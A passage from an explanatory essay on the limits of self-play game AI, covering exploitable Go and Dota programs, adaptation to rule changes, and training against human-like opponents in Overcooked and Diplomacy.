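An opponent can also benefit from studying a program even without finding a catastrophic blunder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two. He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, which let him place two stones before KataGo's first move. In casual games against the program FineArt, professionals with the same handicap lose about 90% of the time.

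Shin didn't use the ring attack. In the second game he chose one of the longest standard opening sequences in Go, which fills a corner of the board and leaves less room for the stronger player to catch up. Morse said that KataGo's play makes sense if the opponent has to work out the complications during the game. Shin had already memorised the answers, which he had learned from KataGo. The program had no information about Shin and no way to represent a prepared opponent.

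The conditions also favoured Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, he had five hours plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns. The organisers had also turned down some of the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games. Lantz's interviewee thought this had probably contributed to Shin's 11.5-point win in the third game. The match is therefore no evidence that Shin could win on equal terms, and nobody can say how much of his success came from preparation rather than skill.

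### Thousands of teams against one bot

OpenAI Five was a self-play system for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. KataGo's attackers had a copy of the program and could play it as often as they liked, but OpenAI Five's opponents had only the games themselves to learn from. In April 2019, days after the system beat the reigning world champions, OpenAI let the public play against it for a few days in an event called the Arena. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, to 29 different teams.

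The bot won 99.4% of its games, and 99% of the teams never beat it. It may have been extremely hard to beat, but the average team played only two or three games, so most had little time to learn its habits.

One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row by repeating a strategy. The other 28 successful teams had at most 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. OpenAI Five didn't learn between games, so it used the same policy against the strategy every time. A human team would probably have changed something after the third or fourth defeat. The winning team may just have been very good, but its reliance on one strategy suggests that it had found a weakness and kept using it.

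A self-play champion can have a 99.4% win rate and still be exploitable, because the win rate measures results against the teams that happened to play it, while exploitability depends on the best possible opponent. Once one team finds a reliable way to win and shares it, the champion's win rate against other teams can fall too.

The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale in competitive Pokémon, where players choose their moves simultaneously. *VGC-Bench* (2025) describes a program that first imitated human games and then improved through fictitious play. It won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Strong players could still adapt and beat it after enough consecutive games. Programs trained specifically to exploit the strongest agents won almost every game. The human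 test involved only three people, but its results are consistent with those of the trained exploiters.

Self-play can also make a program harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested this in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about hidden digits, by training new attackers against successive frozen versions of a self-play program called Solly. The attackers earned less against later versions, but they still gained about a quarter of a unit per round.

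### Libratus repaired itself overnight

Libratus, the poker program that beat four professionals in 2017, changed during its match. The professionals played 120,000 hands and shared $200,000 according to their results. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each set of cards in two games and swapped the hands, so that one professional received the cards Libratus held against another.

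The professionals compared notes in the evenings and looked for bet sizes that Libratus handled badly. This was sensible because Libratus, like the earlier bots, had trained with only some of the possible bet sizes. Libratus recorded the bets they used. Overnight, a supercomputer selected the most important missing sizes, based on how often the professionals used them and how far they were from sizes already covered, and calculated new responses. Jimmy Chou, one of the four, said during the match that the weaknesses they found disappeared by the next day.

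Libratus won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, a very large margin against specialists and about three times Pluribus's later rate. The overnight repairs were only part of the reason, since Libratus also recalculated its policy during a hand, as Pluribus later did. The match included no version without the repairs, so their contribution can't be measured. Pluribus beat professionals without adapting to them, so a program that doesn't learn from its opponents isn't always easy to beat.

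The repairs took away the advantage the ten-win team had in the Arena. A weakness that players can exploit only until midnight is worth much less to them than one they can exploit all week. But Libratus had unusually good conditions for repair. It could see every bet, the rules defined exactly what each bet meant, and it could practise its new response thousands of times before the next session. The supermarket in a price war would first have to notice that its rival had found a weakness, and then guess why the rival's plan was working.

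### Practising against specialists

Another remedy is to look for weaknesses before the match. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build economies and armies while seeing only part of the map. AlphaStar first learned from human games, then trained in a league of programs with different roles.

The main agents trained to be good all-round players. They played against themselves and an archive of earlier programs, with extra games against those that still beat them. The main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, so they could use strange strategies that would fail against everyone else. League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole population. When an exploiter succeeded, a frozen copy joined the archive, and the main agents had to learn to beat it without forgetting how to beat the others.

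Training against exploiters addresses the problem of two copies that share a blind spot, because an exploiter is rewarded for finding the mistake, not for playing well in general. In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's factions and rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. But its opponents on the public server didn't know which account belonged to the program, so the rating measures how AlphaStar did against strong players unfamiliar with it. It is much weaker evidence of how AlphaStar would do against a team that had studied it for a month.

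Wang and colleagues suggested leagues as a possible defence for Go. The nine-round defence that Tseng and colleagues tested resembles a very small league with one line of exploiters, and new ring attacks still worked against it. A larger and more varied league might do better, but it would require training many more exploiters.

*Digital Red Queen* (2026), by Kumar and colleagues at Sakana AI and MIT, used a growing archive of past winners in Core War, a game in which short programs compete to control a simulated computer. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program until it could beat its predecessors, and the winner then joined the archive. The researchers also tested the programs against human-written ones that had played no part in the training. Over many rounds the evolved programs became better at beating these opponents, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour.

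This is good evidence that practising against a varied history can produce skills that carry over to unfamiliar opponents. But the human-written programs were fixed. None of their programmers watched an evolved program play and then wrote a new one to defeat it, which is what KataGo's attackers did.

### What the studying opponent needs

To exploit a policy, an opponent needs chances to observe it and time to use what they learn before it changes. KataGo's attackers had plenty of both. In a one-time contest between strangers, the opponent may have neither, and a high average level of play is then a better guide to the result.

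Keeping a system secret protects it less than one might expect. People were able to use the ring attack against FineArt without access to its network because programs trained in similar ways had similar weaknesses. A rival who can't obtain a company's planning system may still be able to rent a comparable one and rehearse against that.

The number of practice games is therefore a poor measure of how well someone has rehearsed a plan. A supermarket could run ten million price wars between copies of its own policy without either copy ever trying the sequence of discounts that makes the policy sell at a loss, and another ten million might add very little. The supermarket would learn more by paying a separate team to beat the policy and starting some of the practice from the situations that team found. If it then follows the resulting policy unchanged for months, its rival can look for the next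 weakness.

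## What happens when the rules change?

KataGo lost to ring attacks in the same game it had practised. In an open contest, the game itself can also change. A new tax can shift the payoffs by making price cuts more expensive. An opponent can gain a move, as when a rival supermarket buys a dairy. A new player can also arrive, such as a foreign discount chain.

### Three changes to the two-target game

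In the original two-target game, the attacker did best by picking A, the richer target, a quarter of the time, which guaranteed an average of 3/4. Suppose an attacker caught at A now loses 2 instead of getting nothing. An attacker who picks A with probability p averages −2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p if the defender guards A, and 3p if the defender guards B. These averages are equal at p = 1/6.

| Attacker's policy | Defender guards A | Defender guards B | Guarantee |
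|---|---|---|---|
| Old: A with probability 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| New: A with probability 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The old policy now guarantees only half as much as the new one, though the attacker may not notice at first. The old policy averages 3/8 against a defender who still guards A three quarters of the time, and falls to 1/4 only when the defender starts guarding A every time. More practice with the new payoffs solves this problem completely, because the list of moves hasn't changed.

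If the old payoffs return but the defender learns to guard both targets at once, every attack yields 0. No other policy guarantees more, so the old policy's exploitability is also 0 and retraining can't improve it. But the attacker's forecast is wrong. If mounting an attack subtracts 1/2 from the payoff, the attacker expected to gain 1/4 on average and instead loses 1/2. The attacker should stay at home or invent a new move, but the practice game included neither option.

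Finally, suppose the defender can again guard only one target, but a second attacker joins the game. Attackers who pick the same unguarded target split the proceeds. In the worst case, the newcomer always picks the unguarded target, which cuts the first attacker's guarantee to 3/8. But the newcomer wants money and has no reason to help the defender. If the two attackers agree to take one target each and share the proceeds, each is sure of at least 1/2. A program that practised the two-player game would never have learned to make this deal.

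### More than twenty operations on OpenAI Five

Dota 2, the video game that OpenAI Five learned by self-play, received an update about every two weeks, according to OpenAI (2018). The publisher, Valve, changed characters, items and the map. OpenAI's engineers also kept changing the system itself, for example by giving it more information about the game. Training from scratch after every change would have taken too long. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the alternative, which the team called "surgery" and performed more than twenty times in ten months.

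Surgery turns the old network into one that accepts the new inputs but plays as before. Suppose the engineers add three inputs that count down to the appearance of certain bonuses. The network's first layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W. The engineers extend this to Ŵ = [W 0], so that the new inputs are multiplied by zero and can't affect any move. If E translates a game state s into inputs, π is the policy and hats mark the new versions, then for every s

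π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s))

Immediately after surgery, the system therefore plays exactly as well as before but doesn't use the new information. It still has to practise, and the zeros change during training if the information is useful.

The equation preserves only the choice of moves. When Valve changed the game, the same move could have a different result, and the system had to learn the new result through further self-play. Berner and colleagues found that the old policy usually played well enough under the new rules to adapt smoothly. They introduced riskier changes gradually, starting with 0% of practice games and working up to 100%. They had learned to do this after giving the network control of "buyback", which returns a dead character to the game. The network used it badly at first, and its whole strategy began adapting to games in which everyone misused buyback.

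OpenAI Five switched to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before its match against the world champions, and won 2–0. In mid-2018 it was playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day, which would be 1,440 years' worth in eight days. The win is good evidence that a self-play system can cope with rule changes. But Valve supplied the new rules as working software, so OpenAI could immediately train the system in an exact simulator of the new version. No enemy provides that in wartime. The system also used only 17 of the game's 117 characters, so it could ignore part of each update.

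Carrying old training forward may also have held OpenAI Five back. After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a new system from scratch on the final version alone. Within two months, and with about a fifth of the computing, it was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The new system also benefited from everything the team had learned the first time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from not having the old habits.

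An earlier rule change is harder to interpret. Until August 2018, OpenAI Five's matches gave each character its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. The standard rules gave each team one courier, which opponents could kill. The extra couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so the system had learned to attack almost without pause. After less than a week of practice with one courier, it lost both its games against professionals at a major tournament. In *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI said it did not believe the courier change was responsible. It said the system needed more training and bug fixes. The opponents were also much stronger than before, and a third party had chosen the characters. Two games are too few to show which of these factors caused the losses.

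### Nine new kinds of chess

If there is time, training from scratch under the new rules avoids old habits. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch for each of nine chess variants. One banned castling, the move that brings the king to safety. Others let pawns move sideways or let players capture their own pieces. They used the same training settings for every variant, and former world champion Vladimir Kramnik helped assess the play.

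Small rule changes affected which moves were good. In the variant where pawns advance only one square at a time, AlphaZero made a knight move that would look like a mistake in ordinary chess, because under the ordinary rules a pawn could advance two squares and attack two knights at once. When pawns could move two squares anywhere on the board, White's average score in the slower games was 54.0%, compared with 50.8% in ordinary chess.

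Tomašev and colleagues wanted to know which variants people would find interesting to play. They didn't test ordinary AlphaZero on the new rules, so their results show that retraining works but not how badly a program plays without it.

### Changing the game without warning

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded tests in which game-playing programs had to respond to changes in a game as soon as they appeared, with no time to retrain. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a version of Monopoly built for this purpose. One team writes the playing program and another alters the game, so the programmers can't prepare for a particular change.

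Even a new colour can matter in Monopoly, because players must normally own every property of one colour before building on any of them. If Boardwalk, the most expensive property, becomes the only lime-green one, its owner can start building at once. A program that ignores the new colour will miss the opportunity. Changes in price can be more dangerous. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) gives the hypothetical example of half the properties suddenly costing five to ten times as much, which would quickly bankrupt a program that kept buying as before.

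In an independent evaluation on altered Monopoly, a program that looked only one step ahead and estimated the value of the resulting position did better than the other teams' entries, according to *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021). Its simplicity may have helped, because a program that calculates from the current rules depends less on what it learned under the old ones.

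In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested adaptation by making Atari video games easier rather than harder, since people also do worse when a game gets harder. Programs trained on the originals did much worse on the simplified versions, across several training methods and network designs, while people did not. The programs had apparently learned shortcuts that depended on details of the original games.

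### Learning the rules from play

A program can also learn the rules itself. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero from DeepMind that uses three functions trained together. The first converts the board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third uses a hidden state to estimate the final result and the probability of each move. MuZero can then search ahead through hidden states without using the real rules.

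In training, it starts from a position in a recorded game and feeds the next five moves into the second function, one at a time. At each step, it compares its predictions with the rewards received, the probabilities its search produced, and the eventual result. The hidden states don't have to resemble the board, as long as they give good predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games. A program therefore doesn't need a written copy of the rules to plan. But the real rules still determined what happened in every practice game, and designers supplied a fixed list of moves.

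MuZero can check its predictions only against what has happened, so its predictions may be wrong for moves it can make but has rarely tried. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured this in three simple environments, including the Atari game Breakout. The model's predictions became less accurate as the policy being tested differed more from the one that had gathered the data. MuZero's search partly avoids the problem by favouring moves that its policy already rates highly, for which the model is more accurate. This makes MuZero more reliable in familiar situations but less likely to discover that an unfamiliar move works.

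Like AlphaZero, MuZero can't consider a move that isn't on the list. If the defender in the target game has only ever guarded one target, the records contain nothing about what happens when both targets are guarded.

The attacker could still learn from experience that something had changed. When both sides use their minimax policies in the original game, a raid yields nothing with probability 3/8. Five failures in a row have a probability of (3/8)⁵, or about 0.7%, so the attacker should be suspicious after wasting five raids. But the failures don't show whether the defender has hired a second guard or is reading the attacker's messages, and the attacker would need to respond differently to each.

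### Players who don't know all the moves

A poker player can give every hidden hand a probability, but nobody can do that for a move they have never thought of. In 1977 the operational researcher Peter Bennett proposed hypergames to describe these situations. In a hypergame, each player has their own version of the game, which may differ from the others' in its players, moves or preferences.

*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates this with a rock-paper-scissors player who doesn't know that scissors exists. With only rock and paper, paper never loses, so this player has no reason to choose anything else. An opponent who knows about scissors then wins every round. Hypergame theorists call an outcome like this "strategic surprise".

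Bennett applied hypergames to the fall of France in 1940, when German tanks attacked through the Ardennes forest, a route French planners had largely dismissed for a major armoured attack. According to *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025), he used the case to show the limits of assuming that both sides see the same game. He analysed the case afterwards, when the missing move was known, and hypergames don't provide a method for finding such a move beforehand.

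Mistaken beliefs about a game can also persist. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) points out that players have no reason to reconsider their beliefs if everyone does what the others expect. Self-play in an incomplete simulator guarantees this, because both copies of the player choose from the same list of moves.

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) adapts the idea of equilibrium to games in which players may not know every available move. In its example, Alice can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue and let Bob choose. Bob has one option that leaves Alice with 0 and another that both players prefer. Alice should continue if she knows about both options, but if she knows only about the first, she should stop, and she misses the better result.

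Halpern and Rêgo's solution specifies what each player would do in every version of the game that someone might believe is being played. A set of policies is in equilibrium if each is a best response within the relevant version. They proved that every finite game of this type has such an equilibrium. Their theory also allows players to learn of new moves during the game. For instance, an investor who uses an unfamiliar trading strategy may reveal it to competitors.

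Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper developed a related theory of games in which players discover moves as they play. They doubted that equilibrium was the right standard, because a player who has just discovered a move has had no chance to learn how others respond to it. They asked instead which actions a player could justify at each point, given what the player knew then.

A player can also suspect that an unknown move exists. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual move", a placeholder whose consequences the player can only estimate. They suggest that a country may become more willing to make peace if it suspects its enemy has an unknown weapon.

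Suppose the attacker in the target game thinks there is a probability r that the defender has some unknown way of stopping every raid. The expected gain from a raid then falls to (1 − r) × 3/4. If a raid uses resources worth 1/2, it is worthwhile only if r is below 1/3. The attacker can therefore decide sensibly without identifying the unknown move, but must estimate r from judgement or the history of similar conflicts, because r can't be estimated from practice in the simulator.

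### Training for unfamiliar rules

The strongest evidence that practice can carry over to different rules comes from programs trained under many sets of rules. For example, an early OpenAI bot that played one-on-one Dota beat other bots but played poorly against people. After OpenAI randomised the health, speed and other properties of units in training, the bot began beating people too.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, went much further by training a program called AdA in a simulated 3D world with a pool of 25 billion tasks. Each task has its own rules for what happens when objects touch. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. Some rules are hidden, so AdA has to experiment. It gets several attempts, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and remembers what happened in earlier ones. Its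 parameters stay fixed during the test, so any improvement comes from this memory.

AdA improved with repeated attempts on more than 80% of new tasks drawn from the same range as its training tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the humans complained of a lag that may have lowered their scores. AdA typically tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently.

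So a program can learn unfamiliar rules within minutes without further training. AdA did worse when a task required a kind of action that was rare in its training. It couldn't solve a task that involved using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. The team also tested it with a partner, but only on tasks where both players had the same goal, so no opponent was trying to hide the rules or change them once AdA had worked them out.

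### Reading new rules and discovering them

Language models have another advantage, because they can read a description of a new rule. They may also recognise a game from the text they were trained on. To test whether models are following the rules or remembering the game, researchers have disguised familiar games. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports tests in which models had to work out the results of several moves from formal rules. Replacing the meaningful words in the rules reduced accuracy only slightly, although ordinary words with the wrong meanings reduced it more than random strings of letters did.

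*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) found similar results when models played disguised versions of noughts and crosses and the matchstick game Nim. The models often recognised the original game from its rules, so they may still have used memorised strategies. A disguised game also has the same best moves as the original, so these tests show how well models read rules, not how well they cope when the best moves change.

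In the puzzle game Baba Is You, players change the rules by rearranging words on the board. *Baba is LLM* (van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn, 2025) tested six models, all now old, and found that smaller models struggled to apply the changes, while larger ones, especially GPT-4o, did better.

In a real contest, a player may have to discover a new rule without reading about it. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with puzzles in which a model draws a path across a grid. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid, and after each failed attempt the game marks the squares that broke a rule. The best of 18 models, Anthropic's Fable-5, solved 24% of the levels. The scoring was somewhat harsh, because a run ended at the first unsolved level and all later levels counted as failures. The models also couldn't write code to help them.

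Ning and colleagues then gave two models the rules. They scored each model on how few actions it needed compared with human players, with a score of 100 meaning it roughly matched them.

| Model | Rules hidden | Rules given |
|---|---|---|
| Opus-5, a leading Anthropic model | 59.9 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model | 8.0 | 10.1 |

Opus-5 could apply the rules almost perfectly once it knew them, so its main difficulty was working them out. The smaller model struggled even when it knew the rules. Training it on other hidden-rule puzzles raised its score from 2.1 to 5.4 on a separate set of games with new rules, which suggests that discovering rules is partly a learnable skill.

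In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, human players too generally did well when they identified the rule and badly when they missed it.

These results mean that it matters how the supermarket learns of a change. A strong language model could read a new competition law and revise the pricing plan the same day. But if the rival has secretly signed an exclusive contract with the dairy, the supermarket first has to infer this from late deliveries and odd prices. Every mistake in the puzzle is marked, whereas a rival has good reason to hide the cause.

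### What carries over from game to game

Self-play might still help with unfamiliar contests if it teaches general reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models through self-play on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game. They then gave the models eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, all unrelated to the games.

| Model | Average before | Average after |
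|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% |

The two Qwen models, which were base models not yet trained to follow instructions, gained the most. Self-play also helped the smaller one more than imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model, which raised its average only to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues found that habits such as working case by case appeared in both the games and the mathematics. The DeepSeek model, which had already been trained to reason, gained only 1.4 points, so some of what self-play taught the base models may be things that ordinary training also teaches.

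Results on other games support the same conclusion. The smaller Qwen model's average win rate over six games, three of them new to it, rose from 18.7% to 59.5% against a fixed opponent after self-play. But the standard instruction-following version of the same model won 57.6% without self-play on these games.

Transfer also depended on which game a model had practised. In a dice game about when to stop rolling, a model trained only on poker won 91.7% of its games against two other specialists, while one trained only on trading won 1.1%. Poker and the dice game both reward calculating odds. The trading model had practised haggling with a copy of itself, and none of these experiments tested that skill on a person.

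## Can practice opponents be made to act like real people?

A program that practises haggling with a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same conventions, knowledge and blind spots. That is why the lever-pulling programs failed with partners from other training runs, and probably why KataGo never discovered the ring attack during self-play.

In a purely competitive game, misjudging the other player may do little harm. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive one, the program plans for the worst case, which is worth 3 points, but gets 7 because its opponent blunders. In the cooperative one, the program assumes its partner will choose the option worth 8 to both of them, but the partner chooses badly and both get 1. Most open contests mix competition and cooperation.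 A supermarket, for example, wants to beat its rival but also to avoid a price war that ruins them both.

### Two cooks in a small kitchen

Carroll and colleagues studied the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it for 20 points. They have 400 time steps to deliver as many soups as they can. The researchers built five kitchens, including a cramped one and one divided by a wall so that neither cook could finish a soup alone.

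For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and split the recordings in half. On each half they trained an imitator, a network that predicts what a person would do next (behavioural cloning), and they used the second imitator as a test partner. They then compared programs trained by self-play, programs trained in a small group, and a program that had practised with the first imitator.

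The self-play and group-trained programs scored very well with partners like themselves but much worse with the test partner. The program that had practised with an imitator did much better with the test partner than they did.

Next, 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of program. The program trained with the imitator scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. In some kitchens, people scored more with it than pairs of people did together.

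The self-play programs failed in mundane ways. In one kitchen, the program used only the top pot and waited for its partner to serve from it while the partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the program circled in only one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

Training with an imitator gave a smaller advantage with real people than with the test partner. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play programs' habits and worked around them. The imitators couldn't learn, so a program trained with one had never practised with a partner who adapts.

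Some participants did not try to cook. They watched the program or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. The researchers dropped 41 games before their main analysis. With all the games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Excluding these players is reasonable in a study of teamwork, but in a contest, players like these are the main concern.

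The imitators were also less varied than the people they copied. In three of the kitchens, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that the imitators' games didn't cover the full range of human play. One response is to practise with a wider range of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a method that collects programs from several self-play runs, including early versions that still play badly. It also proposes a network that generates new partners. A small amount of human data can steer these partners towards human behaviour.

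### Diplomacy without human examples

Diplomacy is a much harder test. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War, and whoever holds 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the supporting order matches the attack exactly, so players need allies even though only one player can win. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and must signal their intentions through their moves.

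Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, it beat top human players with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck, although they could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. (A program trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of the time, much as KataGo's attackers did.)

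The results were different in the seven-player game, where the researchers put one program at a table with six copies of another. A score of 14.3% means the single program did as well as the average player.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
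| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play starting from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play starting from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

A single DORA did worse than average against six copies of SearchBot, but a single SearchBot did even worse against six DORAs, so DORA wasn't simply a weak player. Each had learned ways of cooperating that worked with copies of itself. Even two DORAs from separate training runs couldn't work together. The program that started from human games did very well among SearchBots, whose play was also learned from people, but very badly among DORAs.

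### Staying close to human play

Practice opponents can be trained to imitate people, but they tend to play worse than the people they copy. A program that practises against them learns to exploit blunders that real players seldom make.

A method called piKL is a compromise. It assumes that each player wants to win but doesn't stray far from what people usually do. Let τ be the imitator's policy, π the policy that piKL predicts for the player, and u(π) that player's expected score given what the others do. The method looks for the π that maximises

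u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

D(π ‖ τ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the moves a that π selects, and is zero if the two policies are identical. λ sets how heavily the method penalises unusual play. If the other players' policies are fixed, the solution gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ).

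Suppose people in some position hold their ground 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, but attacking is worth one point more. With λ = 10, piKL predicts an 11% chance of an attack, almost the same as the imitator does. With λ = 1 the prediction is 23%, and with λ = 0.2 it is 94%.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced the method and tested it on 226 human games of no-press Diplomacy. With a suitable λ, the method predicted people's moves as accurately as the imitation model did and played much better.

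If τ(a) is zero, the formula gives the move zero probability, however much it is worth. The method can therefore predict that people will make a familiar move more often when it is worth more, but not that they will make a move to which the imitator gives zero probability.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined piKL with self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. During practice, λ varied, so some simulated players stayed close to human play and others played more for the score. Diplodocus used a very low λ to choose its own moves. It therefore modeled other players as acting roughly like people, but could choose better moves for itself.

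They tested it in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which one.

| Program | Practice opponents | Average score over 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Copies held close to human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Copies held less close to human play | 26% |
| BRBot | Imitators of people | 23% |
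| DORA | Unrestricted copies | 13% |

Diplodocus-High ranked first among the 43 participants with at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. The standard errors are three or four points, so the tournament clearly shows that human data helped, but it doesn't show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best human players. In a larger test against other programs, both versions of Diplodocus beat BRBot by about ten points.

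Some researchers have tried to train programs without human data that can still work with people, as with the relabelled levers. Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that these methods had shown some success in simplified settings but hadn't competed with people in large cooperative games.

### Cicero and its 125,261 games

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and nothing they promise is binding. Self-play from scratch can't prepare a program for this, because two copies of it won't learn English from each other. Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* in 2022, learned from the records of a Diplomacy website. These contained 125,261 games, about 40,000 of them with messages, and 12.9 million messages.

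Before each move, an imitator predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversation so far. Cicero then uses piKL to adjust these predictions for what would benefit each player, and chooses a good move in response. A language model writes messages that fit the planned moves, and filters remove any that are nonsensical or reveal too much.

Cicero predicts whether players will keep their promises without using a separate lie detector. A promise leads the imitation model to predict the promised move, but piKL predicts that the player will break the promise if doing so would benefit them enough. In one example, Cicero played France and proposed a truce to England. Cicero put the chance of a withdrawal at 85% when England agreed, and the chance of an attack at about 90% when England replied with hostility.

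Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who didn't know it was a program. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Negotiations lasted only five minutes a turn, which probably helped hide Cicero's mistakes. It considered only how a message would affect the current turn, not how it might build or damage a relationship.

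Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) then tested Cicero against people who knew programs were playing, in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. Two to four people played in each of 24 games, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. By the end of a game, people could usually tell which players were programs. People admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to one another. Cicero had learned from games between people, but people treated a known program differently.

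Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. For each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did. It owed this more to its tactics than to its diplomacy. Its attempts to talk people into a move succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 21% when people tried to persuade each other.

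Recorded human behaviour remedied self-play's failure in both Overcooked and Diplomacy. Only about 16 games per kitchen were enough to help in Overcooked, but those recordings came from the same kitchens as the test, and Cicero's came from the same board game. The supermarket may have records of one earlier price war with its rival, from when the rival had a different chief executive. A unique event, such as the first takeover battle between two particular companies, has no earlier rounds to record.

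### Language models as simulated people

A language model is trained on accounts of many price wars, crises and quarrels, so it might be able to stand in for an opponent even if there is no record of that opponent in a similar contest.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional US-China crisis near Taiwan. The experts formed 48 teams, which advised the US president at two points and could choose from 21 actions, such as holding fire or increasing defence production. The researchers then asked three OpenAI models to simulate teams of experts in the same game.

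| Model | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 |

An action counted as a match if a statistical test found no significant difference. With only 48 human teams, such a test can miss real differences, so these figures may overstate how closely the models matched people.

The simulated teams also lacked variety. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. When a model wrote out a team's discussion, the members agreed far too readily. A company that wants to rehearse against a reckless rival would learn little from a simulation like this.

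All three models are old, and newer ones are far more capable but may not be better stand-ins for people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that language models often reproduce the overall distribution of human choices, including in games of trust and fairness. But the results depend on the wording of the prompt, and some models are more cooperative than people. More capable models also tend to be more deterministic. If a hundred managers would respond to a price cut in five different ways, a model that nearly always gives the same response prepares the supermarket for only one of those ways.

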